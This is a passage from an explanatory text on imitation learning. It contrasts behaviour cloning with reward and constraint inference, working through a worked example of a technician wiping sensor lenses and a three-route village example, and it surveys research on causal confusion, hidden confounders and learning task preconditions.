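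If the ten slow choices had been random mistakes, the chance that all ten would fall on the wipes and none at the forks would be about 1 in 850 million. An engineer who checked which actions the reward didn't explain would quickly notice the wiping. But this pattern shows only that the technician wiped consistently, not that the wiping was necessary. Sylvia trimmed her ham just as consistently, although she didn't need to.

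### Two ways to keep the wipe

The engineer could add a feature for whether the lens is clean when the machine takes a reading. The learner can then explain the wiping by assigning more reward to a clean reading than to saving a minute, so the planner keeps the wipe. The planner can also skip the wipe when rain has already cleaned the lens, which a simple copier might not do.

A reward for each wipe would explain the demonstrations as well as a reward for a clean lens, but it might lead the planner to wipe the same lens repeatedly. Even with the second reward, the demonstrations show only that a clean lens is worth at least the minute it takes to wipe. Its actual value is 5 points, since wiping raises the chance of a correct reading from 50% to 100%. If a new cover made wiping take three minutes, the demonstrations would not be enough to determine whether to keep wiping. The engineer can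 add a clean-lens feature only after suspecting that dirt matters, so this remedy requires somebody to understand the step.

Alternatively, the engineer can make the planner stay close to the demonstrations. Suppose the planner loses 2 points each time it departs from what the technician did. Dropping a wipe saves 1 point but loses 2, so the planner keeps the wipe without having any explanation for it. Machines can also learn fixed limits on behaviour, or the conditions that each step requires, but these need separate methods.

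This penalty plays the same role as pL in the keep-or-drop rule, because the planner keeps an unexplained step whenever the penalty for skipping it outweighs the time saved. If wiping took three minutes, the planner would drop it, even though it would still be worth doing. A larger penalty would keep the wipe but also more useless steps. The engineer has to guess how much unexplained steps are worth, but doesn't need to know which ones matter.

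### When the site changes

Now suppose a fence blocks the path to the first sensor. A machine that repeats the technician's movements stops at the fence, takes no readings and uses 50 minutes, so it scores −50. A planner with a complete reward takes a five-minute detour, wipes every lens and scores 45. A planner whose reward leaves out the clean lens takes the same detour but scores only 5.

Copying therefore loses 95 points when the path is blocked, compared with planning from a complete reward. Planning from a reward that leaves out the clean lens loses 40 points whether or not the path is blocked. Let q be the chance of a blocked path and r the chance that the inferred reward leaves out something as important as the clean lens. Copying does better when the expected loss from changed conditions is smaller than the expected loss from an incomplete reward, which here means 95q < 40r.

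| | Chance of a blocked path (q) | Chance of an incomplete reward (r) | Expected loss from copying | Expected loss from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled site, poorly understood task** | 5% | 50% | 4.75 | 20 |
| **Building site, well-understood task** | 40% | 10% | 38 | 4 |

If the reward is certain to be incomplete, copying wins as long as fewer than 42% of rounds are blocked. If the copier went home as soon as it got stuck, it would lose only about 45 points on a blocked round, and the limit would rise to 89%. The planner with the penalty does better than either in this example. It wipes every lens and still goes round the fence, because it loses far fewer points by taking a detour than by losing all the readings.

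If a machine gets stuck at a fence, someone will probably notice the same day, but wrong readings look just like right ones and could go unnoticed for months.

A cloned policy is more flexible than a recording because it chooses each action from what it observes. But if the demonstrations contain no fences, it has no examples of how to respond to one. Its own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. A policy with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and the demonstrations may not show how to recover.

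### Copying the right action for the wrong reason

Even on an unchanged site, a cloned policy may respond to the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts most of the braking, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light doesn't start braking.

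De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some an extra cue showing the expert's previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held out from training. When the networks had to act, those with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the cue improved the network's predictions but made it play worse. Testing a copy on further demonstrations can therefore miss this fault.

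They also point to an earlier driving study in a realistic video game. Policies given a record of the car's recent path predicted the expert better than policies without it, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot between runs.

To correct the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that reflected the expert's real reasons. They searched either by running candidate policies and comparing their total scores, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagreed. Comparing scores found the right inputs for the two control tasks within tens of trials. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games. Both methods need information that the original demonstrations lack. A score would help with an opaque step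 only if it reflected what the step does. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither scores nor a live expert because they vary the state in which the system starts.

In these tests, the researchers added the misleading cue on purpose, but ordinary observations can contain one too. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a cloned Pong player that relied on the on-screen score. Learned rewards can also depend on the wrong causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes three robot tasks in which this happened to rewards learned from people's preferences, even with many preferences to learn from.

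The robots have since become much more capable, and many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. But *PerturBot* (2026) points out that cloning still rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated action, whatever evidence the policy uses. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several findings that such models carry out familiar tasks even when the instruction is missing or has changed, which suggests that they sometimes rely on the scene instead.

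More demonstrations do not necessarily help. A million more drives with the dashboard in view would still show the light coming on with the brakes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that extra data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue more generally that more data alone cannot reveal whether a hidden factor causes a correlation. Finding that out takes background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

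### When the expert sees more than the learner

De Haan and colleagues' networks went wrong because they had too much information, but a learner can also have too little. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a machine that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The human drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show it.

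In their simplified version, the traffic has two possible states, the tail light is on or off, and the right action depends on the combination. The expert sees both and is always right. The drone records only the traffic, and in either traffic state the expert chooses each action half the time. A learner that copies these frequencies exactly is right only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can work out, from what it observes, a policy that gives the same distribution of results as the expert's. The policy must do so in every model that fits a given causal diagram, which shows what influences what. Cloning is safe if the learner observes everything that influences the expert's choice. More generally, the performance is imitable if and only if the learner observes a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's action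 and the result, except the action's own effect. A hidden tail light does no harm if it influences the driver but has no other bearing on the result.

Using more of the available information can make imitation worse. In a variation on the highway example, the drone also sees a car on the left braking. That car responds to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affects the result. A learner that responds to the car's braking therefore makes its own speed depend on the weather, although the expert's speed did not. In simulations, the error in matching the expert's distribution of results was 0.002 for a learner that ignored the braking and 0.29 for one that used it.

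The recorded data may make imitation possible even when the diagram alone rules it out. If the action affects the result only through something the learner can observe, the learner can sometimes choose a policy that reproduces the expert's results at that intermediate step.

The technician's round shows how faithful copying can be the wrong response to missing information. Suppose only half the lenses are dusty, she wipes only those, and the learner's camera cannot detect dust. A cloned policy wipes half the lenses at random. Before subtracting for walking and reading time, the technician scores 9.5 points per sensor and the cloned policy 8.25. Wiping every lens would score 9, although half the wipes would be useless. The learner cannot work out from the demonstrations that wiping every lens would score higher than copying, because they don't show which readings were right.

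Later work extends these results to longer and messier tasks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a condition for successful imitation over a series of decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees. Its method uses the earlier part of each demonstration to correct for these hidden influences, and the paper sets an upper limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert.

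Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, adapted the approach to tasks with many steps, where earlier causal methods had worked poorly. Every method they tested that ignored causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour. But they chose test environments with hidden influences, so the result shows that cloning can fail badly but is not evidence of how often it fails.

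### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

A machine that infers a reward depends on its model of how the demonstrator chooses. In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate calculated how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They found that a learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates more error, and can still identify the best policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy tolerates an amount of error between these two.

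This tolerance would not have preserved the wipe in the two-feature example. Skalse and Abate's results assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers, but no combination of the two features, readings and time, can represent a clean lens.

All three models are sensitive to errors about the discount rate or about what each action leads to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about either assumption, there is no guarantee that the distance will stay below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

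An invented example shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.90, the later penalty counts as 900, so the two cancel. A learner that uses this rate cannot tell from behaviour whether the true reward includes them. If the correct rate is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and each visit loses 10 points. A planner using the correct rate might then avoid a room that the demonstrator had good reason to enter.

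These worst-case results show that a large error is possible, not that it is typical. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the rewards the learner considers may remove some of the bad cases. They are also mainly interested in learning what people want, whereas a machine that only has to reproduce a task can use the wrong reward, as long as it leads to the right behaviour.

The main advantage of inferring a reward over copying is that the machine can plan when conditions change. But the 2022 paper shows that none of the standard models guarantees that a learned reward will still give the right policies when the results of actions change, as when a new fence is added. (A change of starting position doesn't cause this problem.) Limiting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify, but also more likely to leave out something like the clean lens.

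### Copying first and building a map afterwards

Some learners can adapt what they copy without inferring the expert's reward. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a walled grid of 100 squares for rewards of different sizes. For the first ten rounds, some learners could observe an expert that already knew the grid. For the last ten, every learner searched without the expert.

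Some of these learners tended to move towards the expert, much as the bumblebees followed their demonstrators. Others gave extra value to any action they saw the expert take. In each group, half learned only which actions were rewarded, while the rest also built an internal map of where each move led and used it to plan.

While the expert was present, all the learners that used the expert did better than those working alone. After it left, the followers without a map did worse than learners that had never seen an expert. The followers with a map kept improving and achieved the best results. Learners without a map could also do well if they had given extra value to the expert's actions.

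Keßler and colleagues then tested versions with two rewards swapped or with different starting squares. The performance of the followers without a map collapsed again. The learners with maps recovered from the swapped rewards, and those that had also observed the expert coped well with the new starting points. Following the expert had taken them to useful parts of the grid, where they could learn for themselves. Other people's solutions had similarly helped the students with the virtual safes.

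This weakens the assumption that a machine must infer the expert's goals to adapt what it has learned. But the simulation does not show that copying is better than inference, because it included no learner that inferred a reward. The walls stayed in place, so the simulation did not test the kind of change that makes the copier fail at the fence. The learners also received each reward as soon as they reached it, which made it easy to correct what they had learned.

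### Hidden cues and hidden steps

None of these experiments tests whether a machine will drop a step because it cannot see what the step does. De Haan and colleagues added a misleading cue, and Zhang and colleagues hid a cue that the expert used. Shao and colleagues, and Tagor and colleagues, also studied hidden influences on the expert's actions or on the results of those actions. The learners in Keßler and colleagues' study could take any route that led to a reward. Skalse and Abate's results are mathematical.

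Researchers could test how machines handle hidden steps by giving a cloned policy and a reward-inferring planner the same demonstrations of a task like the technician's round. One step would affect only the accuracy of the readings, which neither machine could check. The researchers could then vary how often the site changed and whether the planner's reward could represent a clean lens, and compare the number and accuracy of the readings. They would also need some demonstrations in which the puzzling step did nothing, since otherwise the test would favor a machine that copied everything.

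## Inferring unstated safety constraints from demonstrations

The planner that skipped wiping the lens did so because its reward left out the clean lens. A machine can also start with a known reward and look for what the expert avoided. If the expert passes up an easier way to reach the goal, something probably forbids it. Researchers call this approach inverse constraint learning. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that applies whatever the reward is, such as never entering a certain state.

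*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a drawing of two bridges. In a simulator, an agent rewarded for arriving sooner learns to take the lower bridge. In the real world, a lion occupies that bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. A learner that sees the detour can infer that it should stay off the lower bridge, even if it knows nothing about the lion.

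The technician's wiping was a detour of this kind, because it took her an extra minute at every sensor. A learner could explain it by inferring a rule against reading a sensor before wiping its lens, and would then keep the wiping step without knowing about dirt. But it could infer a needless rule in the same way from watching Sylvia trim the ham.

### Rewards with a limit

Engineers describe such tasks as constrained decision problems. Each step earns a reward R and may also add a cost K, which counts only towards a limit. The policy has to maximise

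E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] subject to E[K₁ + γK₂ + γ²K₃ + …] ≤ b,

where b is the budget. If b is zero and costs are never negative, the policy must avoid everything that has a cost, which makes the constraint hard. A budget above zero makes it soft. A delivery robot with a soft constraint might cross a lawn now and then, as long as its expected total stays within the budget. In the inverse problem, the learner knows R, sees demonstrations and has to find K.

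The learner also needs a model of how the expert chooses. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a maximum-entropy model for hard constraints. The probability of a trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) is

P = e^(βR) / Z if the constraints permit it, and 0 if they don't.

Here R is the trajectory's total reward, and β is higher for experts who make fewer mistakes. Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted trajectories, so the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding some trajectories makes Z smaller and the remaining ones more likely. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

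### Three routes to a village

In an invented example, three routes lead to a village. Route A has length 4, B has length 6 and C has length 10, and a traveller chooses each route with probability proportional to e^(−length). With no constraints, the traveller takes A 88% of the time, B 12% and C 0.2%. The learner sees ten trips, all along B.

| Constraint | Chance of taking B on one trip | Likelihood of ten trips along B |
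|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | About 6 in ten billion |
| A is off limits | 98% | 0.83 |
| C is off limits | 12% | About 6 in ten billion |
| A and C are both off limits | 100% | 1 |

A ban on A makes the ten trips more than a billion times as likely. Adding a ban on C raises the likelihood only from 0.83 to 1, because C is so long that hardly anyone would take it anyway. A learner that started with a 10% probability that C was banned would end with about 12%. It would need to see about 165 trips, all along B, before the evidence favoured a ban on C by 20 to 1.

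Forbidding everything the expert didn't do gives the highest likelihood in the table. This is true in general, so a learner that maximises likelihood will infer far too many constraints unless it is penalised for adding them.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers constraints that each forbid a single state, action or feature of the environment. In each round, it adds the one that removes the most remaining probability without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would only slightly reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the predicted behaviour, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. In the route example, a ban on A lowers the divergence from 2.13 to 0.02, and a further ban on C lowers it to zero. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main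 tests, the algorithm would forbid A and stop.

They chose this measure partly because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but that can also be a weakness. If C were open, the chance that 1,000 travellers avoiding A would all take B is less than 1 in 70 million, yet the algorithm would still stop before forbidding C. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that weighs the likelihood of the demonstrations against the size of the constraint set. If the penalty for an extra constraint stayed fixed while demonstrations accumulated, the learner would eventually forbid C.

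Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that a set chosen this way, whatever its size, removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

They first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, using 100 simulated demonstrations of travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly anyone heading right would make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising, as with route C. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. This was an easy test because the simulated experts behaved exactly as the model assumes.

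In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already estimated a baseline reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear.

An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), generates trajectories that would have served the expert better than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe. It then looks for a set of unsafe states that fits both these trajectories and the demonstrations. Several sets may fit, so *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as definitely safe or unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data classifies it that way. By this standard, A is unsafe, B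 is safe and C remains undecided.

### Constraints in a neural network

Checking every state and action separately is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar and colleagues instead trained a neural network to give each combination of state and action a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Training alternates between two stages. A policy first learns to maximise reward under the current scores. Training then lowers the network's scores for what this policy does and the expert doesn't, and raises them for what the expert does. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1 to discourage unnecessary constraints.

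One of their tests was a boat-race game in which the agent should sail clockwise round a track. The agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile, so an agent that knew only the reward moved back and forth over one tile. After learning constraints from an expert that sailed clockwise, the agent did the same. The other tests used two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which can walk backwards more easily than forwards. The researchers put everything more than three units behind the starting point off limits, and the robots learned to match the expert's reward.

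A modified version of a standard imitation method did equally well in these tests. The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple one that moves in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the new method's constraints, both robots performed as well as an expert. With the imitation method's constraints, they never broke the true constraint but received less reward than robots given no constraint. The imitation method's constraints apparently forbade so much that the new robots couldn't perform their tasks.

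The network scores each moment separately, so it can represent a ban on entering a place, but not a rule such as "wait nine nights" unless the state description includes how long the learner has waited.

### Using several tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why learning from a single task often leads to too many constraints. Many algorithms encourage the policy to vary its behaviour, so it sometimes visits every place it can reach. A learned constraint can most easily separate this policy from the expert by forbidding every place the expert did not visit.

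Demonstrations of different tasks can correct this. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and an expert doing both jobs will visit more of the kitchen than an expert doing one. Kim and colleagues' method trains a separate policy for each task, then chooses one constraint, K, that makes

the average over tasks of [learner's expected total K − expert's expected total K]

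as large as possible. It repeats these two stages, so that each new set of policies has to respect the latest constraint.

The route example shows how much a new task can help. Suppose the traveller starts from another point, where A has length 10, B has length 7 and C has length 4. If A is off limits and C is open, she will take C 95% of the time. One trip along B from this point therefore favours a ban on C by about 21 to 1, slightly more evidence than 165 trips from the original starting point. If she takes C instead, the learner knows that C is open.

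Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the method had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their results didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

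Recovering a constraint exactly requires much more data. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can do it if it sees a distinct optimal expert for each combination of state and action, and if the constraint prevents each expert from getting a higher reward. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, that means 400 experts. They argue that exact recovery is the wrong aim for realistic problems, because a robot's learned constraint needs to be accurate only in places the robot has reason to go.

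They therefore prove a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same source as the demonstrated ones, and the learner has seen enough demonstrated tasks, its policies will on average be nearly as safe as the experts' and get nearly as much reward. But policies that are safe on average can still be unsafe in rare tasks. If a hazard matters in one task out of 200, there is a 61% chance that it matters in none of 100 demonstrated tasks.

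A robot can also request the demonstrations it needs. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses its current estimate of the constraint to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. In simulations and on real hardware, it inferred constraints more accurately than a version that chose starts and goals at random. In the route example, such a learner would request a trip that starts where C is the shortest route.

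### When the learner does not know the reward

The methods above require a known reward because they compare the expert's behaviour with behaviour that would have earned more reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoCoRL, a method without this requirement. CoCoRL treats the demonstrations as examples of safe behaviour and permits only mixtures of them.

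Suppose one safe driver averages 30 km/h and stays 10 metres behind the car in front, while another averages 50 km/h and stays 30 metres behind. If each constraint is a limit on some weighted sum of speed and distance, a driver who averages 40 km/h and 20 metres must also satisfy every constraint. Driving at 50 km/h and 10 metres behind isn't a mixture of the two, so the method doesn't permit it. The method also doesn't permit driving at 30 km/h and 30 metres behind, which looks safer than either demonstration, because it has no information about whether higher or lower speeds and distances are dangerous. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

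They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail on these problems. An expert who is allowed to use a shortcut on at most half of all trips might do best by tossing a coin each time. Any ordinary reward has at least one best policy without randomness, so a planner using the inferred reward might take the shortcut every time. There also isn't always a single penalty that works for different tasks. A penalty large enough to stop a robot from taking a forbidden shortcut that saves two minutes may not stop it when the shortcut saves ten.

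The first experiment tested CoCoRL on 100 random versions of a 10-by-10 grid that limited how often an agent could visit certain squares. CoCoRL always found safe policies, including when the goals changed and when the agent's moves became more reliable. None of the methods that inferred a reward was consistently safe. An idealised copier, which chose the best demonstrated policy for each new goal, matched CoCoRL until the agent's moves became more reliable, and then it was unsafe.

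The second experiment used a simulated road junction. The demonstrations showed only left and right turns, but the learner then had to drive straight on. With around 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL was safe and effective. The policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. When the program could not find a policy within CoCoRL's safe set, the car stopped before the junction, which counted as safe but earned no reward. On a real road, a car that waits indefinitely might create dangers missing from the simulation.

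Kim and colleagues object that this approach only replays what experts have done, so the learner may perform very badly on a new task. The junction experiment shows that mixtures can sometimes cover a new task, but the objection is fair when there are few demonstrations. Given ten trips along route B, CoCoRL would permit only B, which is close to faithful copying.

### Other explanations for a detour

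A preference can explain a detour as well as a ban can. If the traveller's dislike of A is equivalent to ten extra units of length, the ten trips along B have a likelihood of 0.83, the same as under a ban. If it is equivalent to five units, the likelihood is 0.52, so the evidence favours a ban by only 1.6 to 1. The difference would matter if B closed. A learner that inferred the milder dislike would take A, since A's length of 4 plus the 5 units of dislike is less than C's length of 10, but one that inferred a ban would take C. A baseline like the one in the obstacle experiment helps distinguish a dislike from a ban. If people used A freely until last month, a long-standing dislike is unlikely to explain the detour.

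The traveller may also take B out of habit. Ten trips count as ten pieces of evidence only if she makes a fresh choice each time. If she chose once and then repeated that choice, the evidence for a ban on A is about 8 to 1, not more than a billion to one. A learner that initially thought 5% of routes were off limits would then put the chance of a ban on A at about 30%.

Making the learner allow for more mistakes does not solve this problem. Suppose it assumes a careless traveller, whose chance of taking a route is proportional to e^(−length/10). Such a traveller would often take C, so ten trips without it would be unlikely if C were allowed. Under this model, the trips are about 170 times as likely if C is banned as they are if only A is banned. A learner that mistakes a habitual traveller for a careless one will therefore infer bans that don't exist.

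Some methods handle imperfect experts in other ways. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's method allows demonstrations to be worse than optimal by a known amount. If travellers sometimes accept routes two units longer than necessary, the trips along B no longer show that A is off limits. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their simulated experts' actions. Their method did not recover the constraint exactly, but the learned policy still outperformed the experts and was just as safe.

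With the maximum-entropy model, a single demonstrated trip along A would rule out a hard constraint against A, because the model gives forbidden trajectories a probability of zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without any violations. This is a particular problem for rare hazards. Suppose A crosses a ford that floods one day in 100, and the expert uses it on every other day. Ten demonstrations on randomly chosen days have a 90% chance of including no flood. In that case, they will all show the expert crossing the ford, and the learner will conclude that it is always safe. Even a demonstration on a flooded day would help only if the learner could observe the water level.

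A learner also can't infer a hazard that the expert doesn't know about. The Fijian women who avoided moray eel would have given an observer evidence of a hazard, because they were passing up food they could have eaten. People who had never discovered the danger would have eaten the eel.

### The expert's brakes

Even when an expert is avoiding a real danger, a learner may infer a different limit from the one the expert intended. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree, and so avoids every situation in which she could no longer stop or steer away in time. She would drive the same way whether the rule forbade only collisions or also forbade these situations. Qadri and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two rules, and that an idealised learning algorithm recovers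 the broader one.

The broader rule can make planning easier, because the planner doesn't have to discover which situations lead to a crash. But the rule depends on the demonstrator's car. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. A car that can slow by 8 needs 25 metres, and one that can slow by 4 needs 50. If all three follow a rule learned from the first car, the second will be too cautious and the third will hit the tree. The rule about trimming the ham depended on the demonstrator's pan in the same way.

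Learning rewards and constraints together does not remove the difficulty. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an inferred reward may fail when both the constraints and the effects of actions can change, unless the researcher restricts the possible rewards. CoCoRL stayed safe in tests where the environment changed, but its researchers had supplied features that could express the true constraints.

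### Too many constraints or too few

The approaches differ most over behaviour that the expert had little reason to try. From the ten original trips along B, they would reach these conclusions:

| Approach | Route A | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, with a threshold of 0.1 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Requiring every constraint that fits to agree | Forbidden | Undecided |
| Forbidding whatever the expert did not do | Forbidden | Forbidden |
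| CoCoRL | Outside the safe set | Outside the safe set |

If B closes, only the first of these learners will set out along C. With a 12% chance that C is off limits and a loss of 100 if it is, the trip is worth making only if reaching the village is worth more than 12. This is the keep-or-drop rule again, and p still comes mostly from the learner's prior belief, since ten demonstrations raised it only from 10% to 12%.

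Researchers usually report both the reward a policy earns and how often it breaks the true constraint. They need both because a policy can avoid every violation by doing nothing useful, as the stationary car at the junction did. Missed constraints are harder to detect. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the algorithm missed the ban on moving up and to the left, but this did no harm because the task gave no reason to break it. A test with a goal in the top-left corner might have exposed the error.

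In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) build this trade-off into the learning algorithm, which values each action by both its reward and how safe the resulting states seem. The policy can therefore become less cautious when there is much to gain. This may suit soft constraints, but it is riskier for a hazard that the demonstrations barely reveal, because a high reward could outweigh a poor estimate of the danger.

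### Learning without breaking the rules

With many methods, the learner may also break a constraint while trying to find it. This is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out that even methods that learn only from recorded data have needed recordings of policies that might be unsafe.

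Their method uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward. It first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more and treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. It also uses a mathematical test for whether a demonstration is the best one permitted. If g is a quantity that must not rise above zero, and λ is how much the expert would gain from a slight loosening of this limit, then at the best permitted behaviour

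λ × g = 0.

Loosening the limit helps the expert only when she is right up against it. A driver who stays at or below 90 km/h to save fuel gives no sign of whether the speed limit is 100 or 120. In simulated robot tasks, the method learned constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recorded data. But it learns how the robot moves only from the demonstrations, so its predictions are likely to be less reliable far from anything the expert did.

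Other recent projects build inferred constraints into control systems. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' approach to train a function that keeps a machine within safe states. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) learns constraints from visual demonstrations.

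*DRIVE* (2025) learns soft constraints for driving by scoring each change from one traffic situation to the next. It gives each change a probability proportional to e^(−φ), where φ is a learned cost, and adjusts φ to make the changes in the expert data as likely as possible. The formula contains no reward, so a manoeuvre can receive a high cost either because it is dangerous or because drivers seldom need it. An emergency swerve might therefore look like a violation.

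Some tests use recordings of real traffic. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) used one dataset of motorway driving and another of lane changes, along with simulated robots and small grids. Recorded drivers have real habits and make real mistakes, which simulated experts often lack. But the results are harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the constraints those drivers were following. Researchers can count the walls that a method missed or invented in a simulated maze, but they may be unable to tell whether a minimum distance inferred from motorway driving reflects safety, local custom or how crowded the road was that day.

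## How robots learn which steps and conditions a task needs

Constraint learners look for what an expert avoided. A robot that has to do the job itself also needs to know what each of the expert's steps achieved and what must be true before that step can work (its preconditions). It can then drop useless steps, reorder the others and plan for a kitchen it has never seen. But it may also drop a necessary step if it cannot record what the step did.

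### From a recording to a plan

The robot first has to divide the recording into steps. For *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007) filmed people in a kitchen full of sensors. In their system, a step begins when a hand grasps something and ends when both hands are free again. A wait involves no grasp, so the nine nights in the stye recipe would not count as a step. *Learning Manipulation Actions from a Few Demonstrations*, by Abdo, Kretzschmar and colleagues, leaves the division to the teacher. Willibald and Lee's (2025) algorithm finds the divisions itself, for tasks in which the robot must also learn how much force to apply.

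The robot then describes the scene before and after each step as a list of facts, such as "the cup is on the mat". Engineers call the templates for these facts predicates, and together they form the robot's vocabulary. The facts that change are the step's proposed effects, and the facts that were true every time before the step are its proposed preconditions. The robot also compares several demonstrations to infer which steps must come before others. Finally, a planner assembles a sequence of steps that reaches the goal and meets each step's preconditions, and fills in details such as where to grip.

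Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, define which facts a plan needs by working backwards from the goal. If a step has preconditions P and makes the facts E true, then

facts needed before the step = P ∪ (facts needed after it − E).

In these terms, a substep is essential if it makes at least one needed fact true. At a single sensor, the technician's goal is a reading, which requires her to be at the sensor and the lens to be clean. Wiping makes the lens clean, so it is essential. But if the robot's vocabulary has no predicate for a clean lens, a reading seems to require only being at the sensor, so the planner leaves out wiping.

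Under the same definition, the robot would keep Sylvia's trimming if its vocabulary included "the ham is trimmed". That was true before every roasting, so it would become a precondition, and the robot's model would treat trimming as essential even though the result doesn't depend on it. The robot tends to keep steps whose effects it can describe and drop the rest, whether or not they matter to the result.

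### What was true every time

The simplest way to learn preconditions is to keep only the facts that were true before the step in every successful demonstration. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot picks up a purple object in one demonstration and a red one in another. Both objects were resting on something else, so the method keeps that as a precondition and drops colour, which differed.

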